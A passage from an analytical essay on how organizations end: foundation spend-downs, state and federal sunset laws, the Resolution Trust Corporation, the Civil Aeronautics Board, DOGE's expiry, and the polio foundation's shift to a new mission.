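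The survey may also overstate how many foundations will close. Most of those that planned to spend down hadn't started. Most had also made the decision some time after they were set up, and a later board could change the plan again. Foundations that had set a timeframe were more likely to have taken practical steps toward closing, though it's hard to tell whether setting a date led them to prepare or whether the more serious foundations did both.

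Founders who decided at the outset to close their foundations mostly wanted to have more impact during their lifetimes and to be involved in how the money was spent. Those who decided later cited a change of heart, family issues, or a belief that the next generation would create its own charities. "Family issues" is a broad term that could include conflict between relatives. A foundation that closes for that reason has still chosen to end, but not because it has finished its work.

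A large majority of the perpetual foundations that answered had never considered any alternative and thought they were unlikely to. This is weak evidence of a drive to survive. Many of them may continue because foundations normally do and nobody has raised the subject. In that case, some might be quite willing to close if somebody suggested it.

The survey also came just before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis. Renz and Wolcheck asked their advisers afterwards whether the results would have been different. The advisers expected more small foundations to close or move their money into donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that another organization administers), because a shrunken endowment might no longer justify the cost of running a foundation. Such an ending is hard to classify as a choice or a failure, because the trustees could carry on, but only by spending a good part of the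 money on keeping the foundation open.

### What the counts allow us to estimate

Organizations end often. A reasonable starting estimate of the hazard rate is about 4 percent a year for new American agencies and about 7 percent for listed companies, though both figures include organizations whose work continued elsewhere. A prediction about a particular agency should also consider its age and who has just won an election.

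No comparable rate exists for chosen endings. The studies record when an organization disappeared, and sometimes whether it merged or disbanded, but hardly ever whether the people in charge could have kept it going. Calculating the rate would require following every organization in a group that had announced closing dates, including those that quietly changed their minds, and none of these studies does that.

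The trade association study gives a rough upper limit on the share of associations that chose to close, rather than merge or turn into something else. If all 355 that disbanded could have continued but chose not to, they would make up 10.6 percent of the associations in the study. Adding the 199 that vanished from the records, and assuming they also chose to close, raises the share to about 17 percent. The true share must be lower, since some of them surely ran out of money.

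## Sunset laws: agencies that expire unless renewed

A sunset law is a general statute that schedules many agencies for review and expiry, so each will end on a known date unless the legislature votes to keep it. Measuring how often planned endings happen requires a large group of organizations with closing dates, and American state agencies under these laws come fairly close. State legislatures have decided whether to keep an agency well over a thousand times since 1976, and they have usually kept it.

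### Where the idea came from

William O. Douglas, later a Supreme Court justice, proposed a blunter version in the 1930s while chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission. He told President Franklin Roosevelt that the government should abolish every agency within ten years of creating it, because otherwise the industries it regulated would capture it. Douglas recalled that Roosevelt "would always roar with delight" and then do nothing (McMurtry 2002, *Federal Sunset Proposals*).

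Congress tried the idea on a small scale in 1972, when it gave federal advisory committees a default life of two years. The Colorado chapter of Common Cause, which campaigns for accountable government, then developed the idea into a general law after growing very frustrated trying to reform the state's regulators. Its version was milder than Douglas's because the legislature could renew an agency as often as it liked.

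Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976, and by 1982, 36 states had one. Political scientists found that early adopters tended to have weak legislatures and large bureaucracies. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, found that the states quickest to pass sunset laws were usually slow to adopt other new policies. This is likely because legislatures with plenty of expert staff could already monitor their agencies and had less need for expiry dates.

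### How an agency comes up for renewal in Colorado

Colorado still uses its law. The Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process* (2026) sets out the present procedure, which for a licensing board due to expire in 2028 would go like this:

1. **Expiry date.** The board's date is in the statute. The legislature can give a new agency at most 10 years, and can renew an existing one for at most 15.
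2. **Evaluation.** A research office in the state's Department of Regulatory Agencies studies the board's performance and recommends keeping it, changing it or letting it end. Its report is due by October 15, 2027.
3. **Draft bill.** The legislature's lawyers turn the recommendations into a bill.
4. **Hearing.** A House committee (a Senate committee in odd-numbered years) hears from the public, the department's director and the board. If the research office wants the board to continue, it must demonstrate that the public needs it.
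5. **Renewal bill.** The committee can let the board expire simply by not introducing a bill. If it does introduce one, the bill goes through both chambers like any other, and members can amend it on the way.
6. **Wind-down.** If no bill passes, the board has one more year to settle its affairs. It must refund part of the fee for any license that would have outlasted it.

A renewal bill may deal with only one agency, so a weak board's friends can't easily attach its renewal to an essential bill.

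The research office that evaluates a board is outside the board, but most of the agencies on the schedule belong to the same department as the office. The law also leaves out the principal departments of state government and basic functions such as tax collection, so the agencies that spend the most money generally have no expiry date.

Advisory committees face easier rules. A new one expires after at most 10 years, with no extra year to wind down, but if it passes its first review, the legislature can continue it indefinitely.

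### The first wave of terminations

In 1981 Common Cause sent a questionnaire to the officials who ran sunset reviews in 35 states, and all 35 replied. Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, reported that the states had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies since 1976. They had terminated almost one in five, modified one in three and renewed most of the rest with little or no change.

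Two-thirds of the people who answered Common Cause's questions named greater efficiency and accountability as a main benefit of sunset laws. Their opinions deserve some suspicion, because their jobs were to run these laws and Common Cause had campaigned for them. The counts of agencies ended are harder to bias, and they show that a sunset law can end quite a lot of agencies in its first few years.

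Terminations then slowed from about 45 a year in the first six years to fewer than eight a year in the next seven. Daniels gives the total as 271 by 1982, from the Common Cause survey, and 325 by January 1989, from a survey that the political scientist Richard Kearney published in 1990. Part of the drop must reflect fewer reviews, because some states had abandoned the process and others had lengthened their schedules. The share of reviews that ended in termination may not have fallen as steeply.

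Florida terminated 90 agencies and Illinois 50, together 43 percent of the 325 terminations Kearney counted. Over the same period, Florida created 104 new agencies, 14 more than it terminated.

### Why the terminations fell off

When the early sunset laws took effect, states had a backlog of boards that did little and had few defenders. Once those were gone, most of the agencies under review were ones that somebody wanted to keep. This effect, called front-loading, can make terminations fall steeply even if legislators stay just as strict.

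Suppose a state has 1,000 boards, of which 200 are dormant and 800 have active defenders. At each review, a dormant board has an 80 percent chance of being terminated, and a defended board has a 2 percent chance.

| Round of review | Dormant boards | Defended boards | Terminated | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 800 | 176 | 18% |
| Second | 40 | 784 | 48 | 6% |
| Third | 8 | 768 | 22 | 3% |

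The numbers are invented, though the first-round rate is close to the one Stephens reported. By the third round, a legislature in this position would have no easy cases left, so it would wrongly appear to have become less willing to abolish agencies.

The economist Ryan Quandt suggests in his summary for the Archbridge Institute that agencies also learned how to get through a review and that the process became routine. This would be a worse kind of front-loading, because useless agencies would survive along with the useful ones. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

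Later figures suggest that sunset reviews continued to eliminate agencies in some states. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose 2015) covers 505 reviews from 11 states, most of them between 2005 and 2014. Of these, 104, or 21 percent, ended in elimination. But 79 of those eliminations were in Ohio, which reviews an unusually large number of small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the share was 11 percent. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware eliminated nothing in a combined 48 reviews.

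The work of some eliminated agencies also continued under other bodies. Maryland ended its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated permanent hair removal, because it had too few licensees to support a separate board. A new committee under the state's nursing board took over regulating electrologists.

### Who pays, and who turns up

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. Kearney, quoted by McMurtry, attributed this to the money and time the reviews took, heavy lobbying, disappointment at how few agencies ended, and a lack of interest from citizens.

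In 1981, 17 states could estimate what a review cost. The average was nearly $12,000, excluding one very high and one very low estimate. The median review took 500 hours of staff time. If fewer than one review in five ended in termination, the reviews cost roughly $65,000 per termination. The terminated agency was often a small licensing board that had never cost the state much. Half the states complained that reviews took too long.

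Before giving up, Illinois had terminated 50 agencies, Arkansas 28, Rhode Island 17, New Hampshire 15 and Montana 5. These five states account for more than a third of all the terminations Kearney counted. He found that, apart from Illinois, the states that dropped out had legislatures poorly equipped for the work, typically part-time with few professional staff. Weak legislatures had been the most attracted to sunset laws, but many couldn't keep up with the reviews.

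In most states the average hearing drew 25 people or fewer, and a third of the officials told Common Cause that they heard only from licensed professionals. Legislators accepted most of the evaluators' recommendations. The officials said that when legislators rejected one, the main reason was pressure from professional associations.

Members of a regulated profession may fight to save their regulator because a license keeps out competitors, and members often sit on the board that issues it. Barbers therefore have more reason to attend a sunset hearing than their customers do. Douglas wanted expiry dates because he expected industries to capture their regulators. Where industries had already done so, the expiry date prompted them to defend the agency.

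Supporters of sunset laws reply that terminations are the wrong measure of success. Stephens argued that the laws were meant to make agencies work better, and that the threat of automatic termination forced legislators to examine agencies they would otherwise have ignored. This argument has some merit, since an agency that needs a renewal bill has a strong reason to accept changes it would normally resist, and about a third of the reviewed agencies were modified. But on this view a sunset law is mainly a way to bargain with agencies that will continue, and its success is little evidence that organizations can be made to end.

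By 2002 McMurtry could confirm active sunset laws in only 18 states. At least 13 had repealed, suspended or stopped using theirs, and several others had kept regular reviews but dropped automatic termination. Florida, which had terminated more agencies than any other state mentioned here, repealed its law in 2011.

### Texas

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977, and it is one of the most admired. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public oversees a permanent staff, who review each agency, starting with whether the state still needs it. The commission holds hearings and votes on recommendations. The legislature must then pass a bill to continue the agency, usually for another 12 years. If it doesn't, the agency can take up to a year to close.

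The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) counts 603 reviews of agencies and programs since 1977. The state abolished the body under review in 42 cases and merged it into another in 54. The commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* describes those 54 bodies as abolished, with their functions moved elsewhere. The other 507 reviews, or 84 percent, led to neither abolition nor merger.

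Outright abolition followed 42 of 603 reviews, or about 7 percent. If every review carried this chance, an agency would go through an average of 1 ÷ 0.07, or about 14, reviews before the state abolished it. With 12 years between reviews, that would take about 170 years. Including the 54 bodies whose functions moved raises the chance to 16 percent and shortens the average wait to about 75 years.

The 170-year figure is a rough guide, and probably too long for an agency that the state could actually abolish. Some of the bodies reviewed can't be ended by a sunset date, including river authorities and agencies that the Texas constitution created. Nine of the 12 bodies reviewed in the 2024–25 round were of this kind, according to the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). If a third of all 603 reviews had been of such bodies, the others would have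 about a 10 percent chance of abolition at each review and an expected wait of about 115 years. Some reviews also come less than 12 years after the last.

The chance of abolition also varies widely between agencies. Nobody expects Texas to abolish its transportation department at any review, but the state might abolish a forgotten advisory board at its first review, so an average of the two chances describes neither agency. The law is also less than 50 years old, so no agency has been through more than a few full cycles, and any estimate of 170 years is an extrapolation.

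Even so, 7 percent every 12 years is about 0.6 percent a year, well below the annual hazard rate of 3.8 percent that Lewis's data imply for new federal agencies, most of which had no sunset date. The comparison is loose, because Lewis counted some reorganizations as endings and Texas agencies can also end between reviews. But it suggests that a change of government is more likely to end an agency than a scheduled review is.

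McMurtry quotes the Texas sunset commission as reporting in 2001 that the state had abolished 44 agencies and consolidated another 11. By 2025 the count of abolished agencies had fallen to 42, while the count of consolidated ones had risen to 54. A cumulative total can't fall unless someone reclassifies cases, so the commission must have changed how it counted at least a few of them. The combined total rose from 55 to 96. Since the number of abolitions didn't grow, the recent endings seem to have been mostly transfers and mergers, though it's hard to be sure without the list of reclassified cases.

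The commission also estimates that its reviews have saved or raised $1.1 billion since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state spent on it. In 2001 it put the return at $42.50 per dollar, and a Nevada study that Baugus and Bose cite put it at $27 for the period up to 2009. The estimates cover slightly different years and the commission has an interest in reporting high returns, but one would expect the return to fall if the early reviews dealt with the worst waste. In a 2009 dissertation, which Baugus and Bose also cite, Jonathan Waller compared states with and without sunset laws and found no statistically significant difference in their spending.

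In 1993 the commission itself was nearly abolished. The argument was that it might have outlived its usefulness, the same argument its staff put to every agency. State senator O. H. Harris, who had served on the commission twice, introduced a bill to abolish it. (Baugus and Bose, writing in 2015, describe this bill as recent, but their source is a 1994 article about the 1993 fight.) The commission survived because it had supporters in the legislature, which is often how agencies survive.

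### The end of the Texas Lottery Commission

The most prominent agency recently abolished after sunset review is the Texas Lottery Commission, which ran the state lottery and regulated charity bingo. Sunset staff found that the commissioners had been passive about important parts of their job and had left the agency without clear direction. The sunset commission then ordered a second review to examine the agency's leadership and study lottery couriers, companies that buy tickets for customers. The agency then made a series of further missteps.

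In the 2025 session the legislature did not pass either of the two bills that would have renewed the agency, and it ceased to exist on September 1, 2025. To keep the lottery, legislators passed a separate bill that moved it and bingo regulation to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, a large agency that already oversees many trades. The bill also banned the couriers and capped the number of tickets a person can buy at once.

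This was a real dissolution, and the sunset date made it easier because the agency's opponents only had to withhold a renewal. But expiry alone would also have ended the lottery, so the legislature had to pass a law to abolish the agency and keep the lottery. A successor entity took over the work, and the lottery itself now has an expiry date of September 1, 2029.

In the same session, the legislature also failed to pass a sunset bill for the Texas Ethics Commission. The commission continued because its sunset date triggers only a review, and its next review is in 12 years. The other agency came to an end because it needed a bill to survive.

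### Did sunset laws make states richer?

Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt claimed a much larger effect in a 2025 article in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. They used about 60 years of data to examine whether states became richer after adopting sunset provisions, treating expiry dates for agencies and regulations separately.

Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares how output per person changed in states that adopted a sunset law with how it changed over the same years in states that hadn't. It assumes that without the law, output would have changed similarly in both groups, after adjusting for known differences. Their second method, synthetic control, compares each adopting state with a weighted average of other states, chosen so that the average closely matches the state's economy before the law. If the state then outperforms that average, the law may be the reason.

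The reported effects are very large, but they differ between sources. In the Archbridge Institute summary, Quandt reports that adopting a sunset law is associated with a rise in real GDP per person of about 27 percent, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, the public release of their data and code, put the increase at $14,000, or 59.8 percent. *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, from the Cicero Institute, where Quandt is chief economist, gives a range of 27 to 60 percent. The estimates seem to use different baselines, since $9,000 is 27 percent of about $33,000 and $14,000 is 59.8 percent of about $23,000.

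Neither figure is believable as the effect of a sunset law. An extra 27 percent over ten years means an extra 2.4 percent of growth a year, which is more than the American economy's usual growth per person, and the larger estimate would require almost 5 percent. Even for the smaller estimate to be right, reviewing a median of ten agencies a year, many of them small licensing boards, would have to have more than doubled the adopting states' normal growth rate for a decade.

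It is more likely that the adopting states would have grown faster anyway. Most of them passed their laws between 1976 and 1979, when oil prices were high, and they included the oil producers Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming. Several industrial states whose economies were about to struggle, including Michigan and Ohio, had not adopted one by 1982. The method can adjust for such differences only if the data capture them well. Quandt reports that the average effect shrinks meaningfully when he leaves out poorly matched states, and that some groups of adopters show small or negative effects.

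The synthetic control results are more modest. Quandt and Jones call their findings robust for only one state, Tennessee, where they estimate a gain of about $3,000 per person from a 1991 law under which administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Because that law covers rules, the estimate provides little evidence about ending agencies. With only one clear result among several states, the gain might also be due to luck or to something else that happened in Tennessee in the 1990s.

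Their interpretation is more plausible than their numbers. They think sunset laws clear out a backlog of low-value agencies and rules once but do not permanently raise growth. This fits the history of terminations quite well, and it could be true even if people did not become 27 percent richer.

### Sunset bills in Congress

Senator Joe Biden introduced the first federal sunset bill in July 1975, the year before Colorado passed its law. More than 70 others followed in that Congress. At Senate hearings in 1976, almost all witnesses supported the principle but had some problem with the details.

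In 1978 the Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill that would have made Congress review nearly every federal program at least once every ten years, with renewal requiring a vote in both chambers. Members of the House preferred a "sunrise" approach, which would have required new programs to state clear goals and report on their progress. The Senate bill never passed the House.

Interest faded in the 1980s as Congress turned its attention to budget deficits. A House subcommittee returned to the subject in 2002 with a bill modeled on the Texas law, and the Bush administration's budget office testified in favor of regular sunset reviews. But Congress kept using expiry dates only for particular laws, such as parts of the Patriot Act.

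Executive Order 14270, which President Trump signed on April 9, 2025, directs ten federal agencies and subagencies to put expiry dates on energy regulations, not on the agencies themselves. Existing regulations would expire after one year and new ones after at most five. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act* explains that an agency can extend a regulation any number of times, for up to five years at a time, after inviting public comment on the regulation's costs and benefits.

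The order lets the agency that wrote a regulation extend it. Under the Energy Department's version, the secretary could do so with a written determination. But the president appoints the secretary, and this president wanted fewer regulations, so a secretary who agreed with him could let one lapse by not signing. Supporters of a regulation would have to persuade an official who may have been chosen partly for wanting to get rid of it, whereas supporters of an agency in Colorado or Texas have to persuade a legislature.

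In *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America's Energy Regulations* (2025), the White House promised that regulations without an extension would expire by September 30, 2026. Three of the main agencies missed that date:

- The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas markets, issued a rule to put expiry dates on 53 regulations. It later rescinded one provision of that rule after an objection, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*. The rest were due to lapse on December 5, 2026, unless the commission extended them. According to Gibson Dunn's *In Response to Executive Order, FERC Phases Out 53 Regulations* (2025), it picked ones that it considered outdated, rarely used or duplicative.
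- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave several of its regulations until January 8, 2027, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) reports. After public objections it spared a requirement to assess how reactors would withstand an aircraft impact, but Morgan Lewis later reported that it had decided to put an expiry date on that one too.
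- The Energy Department issued its sunset rule in May 2026 and withdrew it on July 9, four days before it would have taken effect, because of adverse comments. Foley & Lardner notes that an identical proposal is still pending, with no date for a decision.

Most objections to the Energy Department's rule concerned repealing regulations without giving reasons. One commenter argued that the regulations would expire even if the department never held the promised comment periods, and that this would be arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make and repeal rules. A group of state attorneys general told the department that the rule "effectively repeals hundreds of regulations".

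The executive order was supposed to make regulators justify every covered regulation again. But the energy regulators chose 53 rules, mostly ones they already thought obsolete, which made the exercise more like an ordinary repeal with a year's notice.

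## Government bodies built to finish and close

A licensing board under a sunset law has ongoing work, such as licensing barbers, and legislators usually renew it. Governments also set up bodies for jobs that can be finished, such as selling off a stock of property or investigating a disaster. The founding law can then set a closing date and name a successor to take over whatever is left.

### The Resolution Trust Corporation

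American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and made long-term loans with the money. When interest rates rose very high in the 1980s, they had to pay depositors more than their old loans earned. Regulators lowered thrifts' capital requirements, and many thrifts moved into riskier investments that would pay only if property prices kept rising. By the end of 1987, 505 thrifts were insolvent. The federal fund that insured their deposits had reported reserves of $6.5 billion seven years earlier, which was far too little. This account follows *Financial Audit* (1996), the final audit of the Resolution Trust Corporation by GAO, Congress's auditing office.

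In August 1989 Congress abolished the insurance fund and created the corporation to deal with thrifts that failed within a fixed period. According to the Resolution Trust Corporation's *Statistical Abstract*, it started with 262 that were already in government hands. Each one went through three stages:

1. **Conservatorship.** The corporation ran the failed thrift while selling or collecting what it could. Across all the thrifts, this reduced assets from $402 billion to $240 billion.
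2. **Resolution.** It closed the thrift and generally transferred the deposits to a healthy institution, along with the money to cover them. This protected 25 million accounts.
3. **Receivership.** It sold the remaining assets, paid other creditors and recovered part of what it had advanced for the deposits. About $8 billion of assets remained unsold at the end of 1995.

The Resolution Trust Corporation closed 747 thrifts at an estimated cost of $87.9 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation* puts its recoveries at about 85 percent of the value of the assets it seized. The cost was high despite these recoveries partly because the thrifts owed $277 billion at resolution and had assets with a book value of only $240 billion. They would have been $37 billion short even if every remaining asset had sold at book value. Estimates of the whole cleanup's direct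 and indirect cost to the government run to about $150 billion.

Congress changed the corporation's deadlines several times:

| Act | Money to cover losses | Last date for taking on failed thrifts | Closing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1989 | $50 billion | August 8, 1992 | December 31, 1996 |
| March 1991 | $30 billion more | No change | No change |
| December 1991 | $25 billion more, usable until April 1, 1992 | September 30, 1993 | No change |
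| December 1993 | Released what was left of the $25 billion | June 30, 1995 (an oversight board's chair picked the exact date) | December 31, 1995 |

The deadline for taking on new thrifts ended up almost three years later than first planned, and the closing date one year earlier. This cut the time between the last new thrift and the closure from more than four years to six months. Congress could shorten the wind-down so much because the corporation didn't have to stay open to sell its remaining property. Under the 1989 act, anything left on the closing date would go to a fund run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the permanent agency that insures bank deposits.

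### Why it closed on time

The corporation's work shrank over time, and outsiders could measure how much was left. By the end it had disposed of about 98 percent of the assets it had taken over. Still, people whose jobs last until everything is sold have a reason to sell slowly. Critics accused the corporation of dumping assets at some times and of taking too long at others, and it was hard for outsiders to tell whether slow sales were due to stalling or care. The closing date in the statute limited how much the staff could gain by delaying.

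In June 1995 the FDIC's chairman, Ricki Helfer, told a Senate committee that the FDIC had managed the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) until February 1992 and had lent it staff (Helfer 1995, *The Statutory Transition of the Remaining Operations of the Resolution Trust Corporation*). Permanent employees had a right to jobs at the FDIC, whether the RTC released them before its closing date or on it. They therefore had much less to lose by helping to close it early than people without guaranteed jobs would have had.

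But only about 1,300 of the 5,200 people who worked at the corporation in April 1995 were permanent, and the rest had appointments with end dates. In early 1992 the heads of the FDIC and the corporation, William Taylor and Albert Casey, had agreed to make nearly all new appointments temporary. Managers could then cut staff by letting appointments lapse, and by 1995 the workforce had shrunk by almost 40 percent from its peak of 8,500. Hiring temporary staff probably did more to make the closure possible than borrowing staff from the FDIC, which had to take the borrowed employees back while it was cutting its own workforce.

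The hiring agreement is better evidence of the managers' motives than the punctual closure, because Congress set the closing date. The managers chose to make the corporation easier to close almost two years before Congress moved that date earlier.

The need for repeated funding votes had more mixed effects. It gave Congress leverage, and the act that released the last of the money also brought the closing date forward. But between April 1992 and December 1993, the corporation couldn't use the rest of the $25 billion to close more thrifts. Insolvent thrifts that stay open tend to keep losing money, so the delay probably made the cleanup slower and more expensive.

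In 1995 GAO's *Resolution Trust Corporation* listed the wind-down among the main remaining risks of the cleanup. A joint task force had been planning the transfer since February 1994. Helfer expected to inherit 300 open receiverships, about 700 active contracts, many unresolved lawsuits and unwanted properties, some of them contaminated with hazardous materials. The employees who moved to the FDIC would spend most of their time on this leftover work, while most of their colleagues' jobs would end on December 31, 1995.

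### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which domestic routes American airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. Congress had made it independent to protect it from political influence, but *Regulatory Reform* (Dudley and Ellig, 2024) includes it among the commissions that seemed to fall under the influence of the industries they regulated. Research found that this kind of regulation tended to keep consumer prices unnecessarily high.

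Some of the case against the board came from inside it. In 1975 a group of its own staff recommended phasing out most of its control over routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became chairman in 1977, let airlines offer lower fares and urged Congress to deregulate the industry. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 then took the board apart on a schedule:

- Its authority over domestic routes ended on December 31, 1981.
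- Its authority over domestic fares ended on January 1, 1983.
- The board itself closed on January 1, 1985, and its remaining duties, such as subsidies for flights to small communities, went mostly to the Department of Transportation.

The order matters because established airlines, which benefited when the board kept competitors off their routes, would have defended it. If the 1978 act had set only a closing date and left the board's powers intact until then, airlines would have had six years to lobby for an extension and a strong reason to do it. Instead, by the end of 1984 they had competed freely on routes for three years and on fares for two. Postponing the closure would not have brought back their old protection. They would have needed a new law restoring the board's powers, which is much harder to get than a later closing date.

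The schedule also kept those powers from passing to a successor department, which could have continued the board's main work of setting fares after the board closed. Congress could also watch what happened at each stage. If service had collapsed in 1982, the board would still have existed and lawmakers could have changed course. Dudley and Ellig cite an estimate that deregulation ended up saving passengers about $12.4 billion a year in 1993 dollars.

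An agency that loses its powers doesn't automatically close. Laws passed in 1980 removed much of the Interstate Commerce Commission's control over railroads and trucking but set no closing date for it, and it lasted another 15 years.

Of the bodies in this section, the board came closest to choosing its own end, though Congress still had to pass the law. Kahn's part in it is weak evidence about self-preservation, because he had come from a university and left for a White House job in the month the act became law, more than six years before the board closed. The staff who backed deregulation in 1975 are a more interesting exception to self-preservation because they had more to lose.

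### Committees and commissions

In 1972 Congress gave federal advisory committees a default life of two years, but the limit has large exceptions. As McMurtry explains, a statute can set a different term for a particular committee, and formal renewal gives any other committee two more years. Renewal requires no vote in Congress, and the agency that a committee advises can normally file a new charter after consulting the office that oversees such committees. The power to extend a committee therefore often belongs to an official who finds it useful.

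Under rules like these, a committee with a short default term can still last a long time. If it had a 90 percent chance of renewal every two years, it would last 20 years on average. Presidents evidently thought many of the surviving committees were unnecessary. In 1993 Bill Clinton ordered agencies to abolish at least a third of the committees that no statute required, and in 2019 Donald Trump gave a very similar order.

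The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 had much less freedom to continue. Congress created it in November 2002 and gave it 18 months to report. When the commissioners needed more time, they had to persuade Congress, which gave them two extra months. They published their report on July 22, 2004, and the commission closed on August 21.

The commission's closing date depended on when it delivered its report. Because that rule alone would have let the commission stay open by delaying the report, Congress also set a deadline for it. The commissioners probably had little wish to stay on anyway. Most were established lawyers or former politicians with other careers, and they had joined to publish the report. They still wanted the government to adopt their recommendations, and they pursued that through a private project after the commission closed.

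### DOGE

On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending and staff. Elon Musk, who led the effort at first, had promised that DOGE's final step would be to "delete itself".

Legally, DOGE had several parts, and only one had an end date. The order renamed an existing technology office, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service. It also created the US DOGE Service Temporary Organization within that office, to end on July 4, 2026, and called for DOGE teams in other agencies. Under the order's text on govinfo, the government's document site, ending the temporary organization does not end any other authority or provision in the order.

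Temporary organizations have a practical advantage in hiring, because federal law lets their heads hire people outside the ordinary civil service process for as long as the organization lasts.

DOGE broke up as a working group well before its charter was due to end. Musk left in May 2025. That November, Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025) quoted Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, as saying "That doesn't exist" when asked about DOGE's status. The Independent's *Musk’s DOGE ‘doesn’t exist’ anymore with eight months left on charter* reported that Kupor's office had taken over many of DOGE's functions.

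The White House disputed that DOGE had ended, telling reporters that it was still at work inside agencies. Defense One (2025) found that DOGE's acting administrator, Amy Gleason, still appeared to be in place, and two federal employees told Fortune (2025) in December that it was still active. Kupor clarified that DOGE might lack central leadership but that its principles were "alive and well".

GAO's *DOGE* (2026), published in August, confirms that the temporary organization formally terminated on July 4, 2026, under the terms of the order. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) reported that its website went offline. DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, about a tenth of the $2 trillion once promised.

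DOGE's closing date faced little pressure. The president had set it by executive order and could have changed it with another, but he had little reason to, since Musk was gone and most of the work had either stopped or moved into permanent agencies. Some of DOGE's agreements with other agencies also allowed for delay. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) describes one with the Environmental Protection Agency that ended on the same date, but that the two sides could extend by signing an addendum.

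GAO identified 206 DOGE personnel who had held posts in the Executive Office of the President, of whom at least 128 had left those posts by the end of January 2026. The count is only a rough guide to what happened to Musk's recruits, because it covers everyone at the renamed technology office, presumably including some who worked there before DOGE existed, and omits DOGE staff who worked only in other agencies. People who left the Executive Office may also have stayed in government. By December 2025 many of Musk's lieutenants had become full-time employees of the agencies where DOGE had placed them, according to OPB's *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration’s agenda* (2025).

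A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) found that nearly two dozen people whom DOGE had hired or vetted were still in government. Gavin Kliger was chief data officer at the Pentagon. Jeremy Lewin, who oversaw much of the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, was running foreign assistance at the State Department. Others had joined the National Design Studio, a temporary White House body of about 100 people that redesigns government websites. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb and a DOGE veteran, leads the studio, which two people close to DOGE called DOGE's spiritual successor.

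The US DOGE Service is also still operating. The White House asked Congress for $35 million for it in April 2026, and one of its officials said that month that it was hiring, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog finds scant records of DOGE ethics training, financial disclosures*. Gleason described its mission as largely the same as the old Digital Service's. What survives under the DOGE name is therefore mostly the earlier office, and the people who did the cutting have left or taken other government jobs.

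The Resolution Trust Corporation's law specified in advance who would take over its debts, lawsuits and files, and auditors checked its final accounts. DOGE's order named no successor, and the White House budget director told Congress that there would be no closing report. In a lawsuit over DOGE's access to Social Security data, the government asked the court to dismiss the case partly because DOGE would not exist after July 4. Judge Ellen Lipton Hollander refused, comparing DOGE to a company that goes out of business but remains responsible for what it did. The Office of Government Ethics, however, told GAO that it can't review a program that no longer exists.

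## Organizations that closed after reaching their goal

Congress set a closing date for the Resolution Trust Corporation, but charities and campaigns usually have none. When one of them reaches its goal, its leaders have to choose between closing it and giving it a new goal. Sociologists call the second choice goal succession, a term that also covers organizations that replace a goal because it no longer matters. The standard example is the American polio charity that became the March of Dimes.

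### The polio foundation looks for new work

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 and put his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. Its 3,100 county chapters collected small gifts from tens of millions of people, and the foundation spent the money on research and patients' medical bills. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) uses the foundation's archives to reconstruct what its leaders did as they saw success coming.

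In 1951, when Jonas Salk began developing a polio vaccine with the foundation's money, O'Connor told a friend, Melvin Glasser, that he felt like the head of General Motors with a car that was "going to be declared obsolete". He asked Glasser to be "in charge of worrying" about the foundation's future.

Glasser commissioned two studies. Gallup surveyed 2,000 members of the public, along with chapter leaders and volunteers. Columbia University researchers interviewed 234 chapter leaders and another 1,000 members of the public about why they supported the foundation and how loyal they were to it. The findings suggested that the foundation could probably move into other health problems if it kept its middle-class volunteers and its system of local chapters under a national headquarters.

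The sociologist David Sills worked on the Columbia study and turned it into a book, *The Volunteers* (1957). e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* says it raised the question of what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once their job is done. Sills answered, roughly, that the foundation could outlast polio because its volunteers had become attached to the organization and its way of working as well as to the cause.

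*Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025) places the book within the research that the foundation itself commissioned while deciding what to do next, although later writers often treat it as a detached study of an organization that continued after reaching its goal. The book also came out a year before O'Connor announced the new program. It is therefore better evidence of why the foundation could continue than of why its leaders wanted it to. The reason O'Connor gave was that closing such a capable organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

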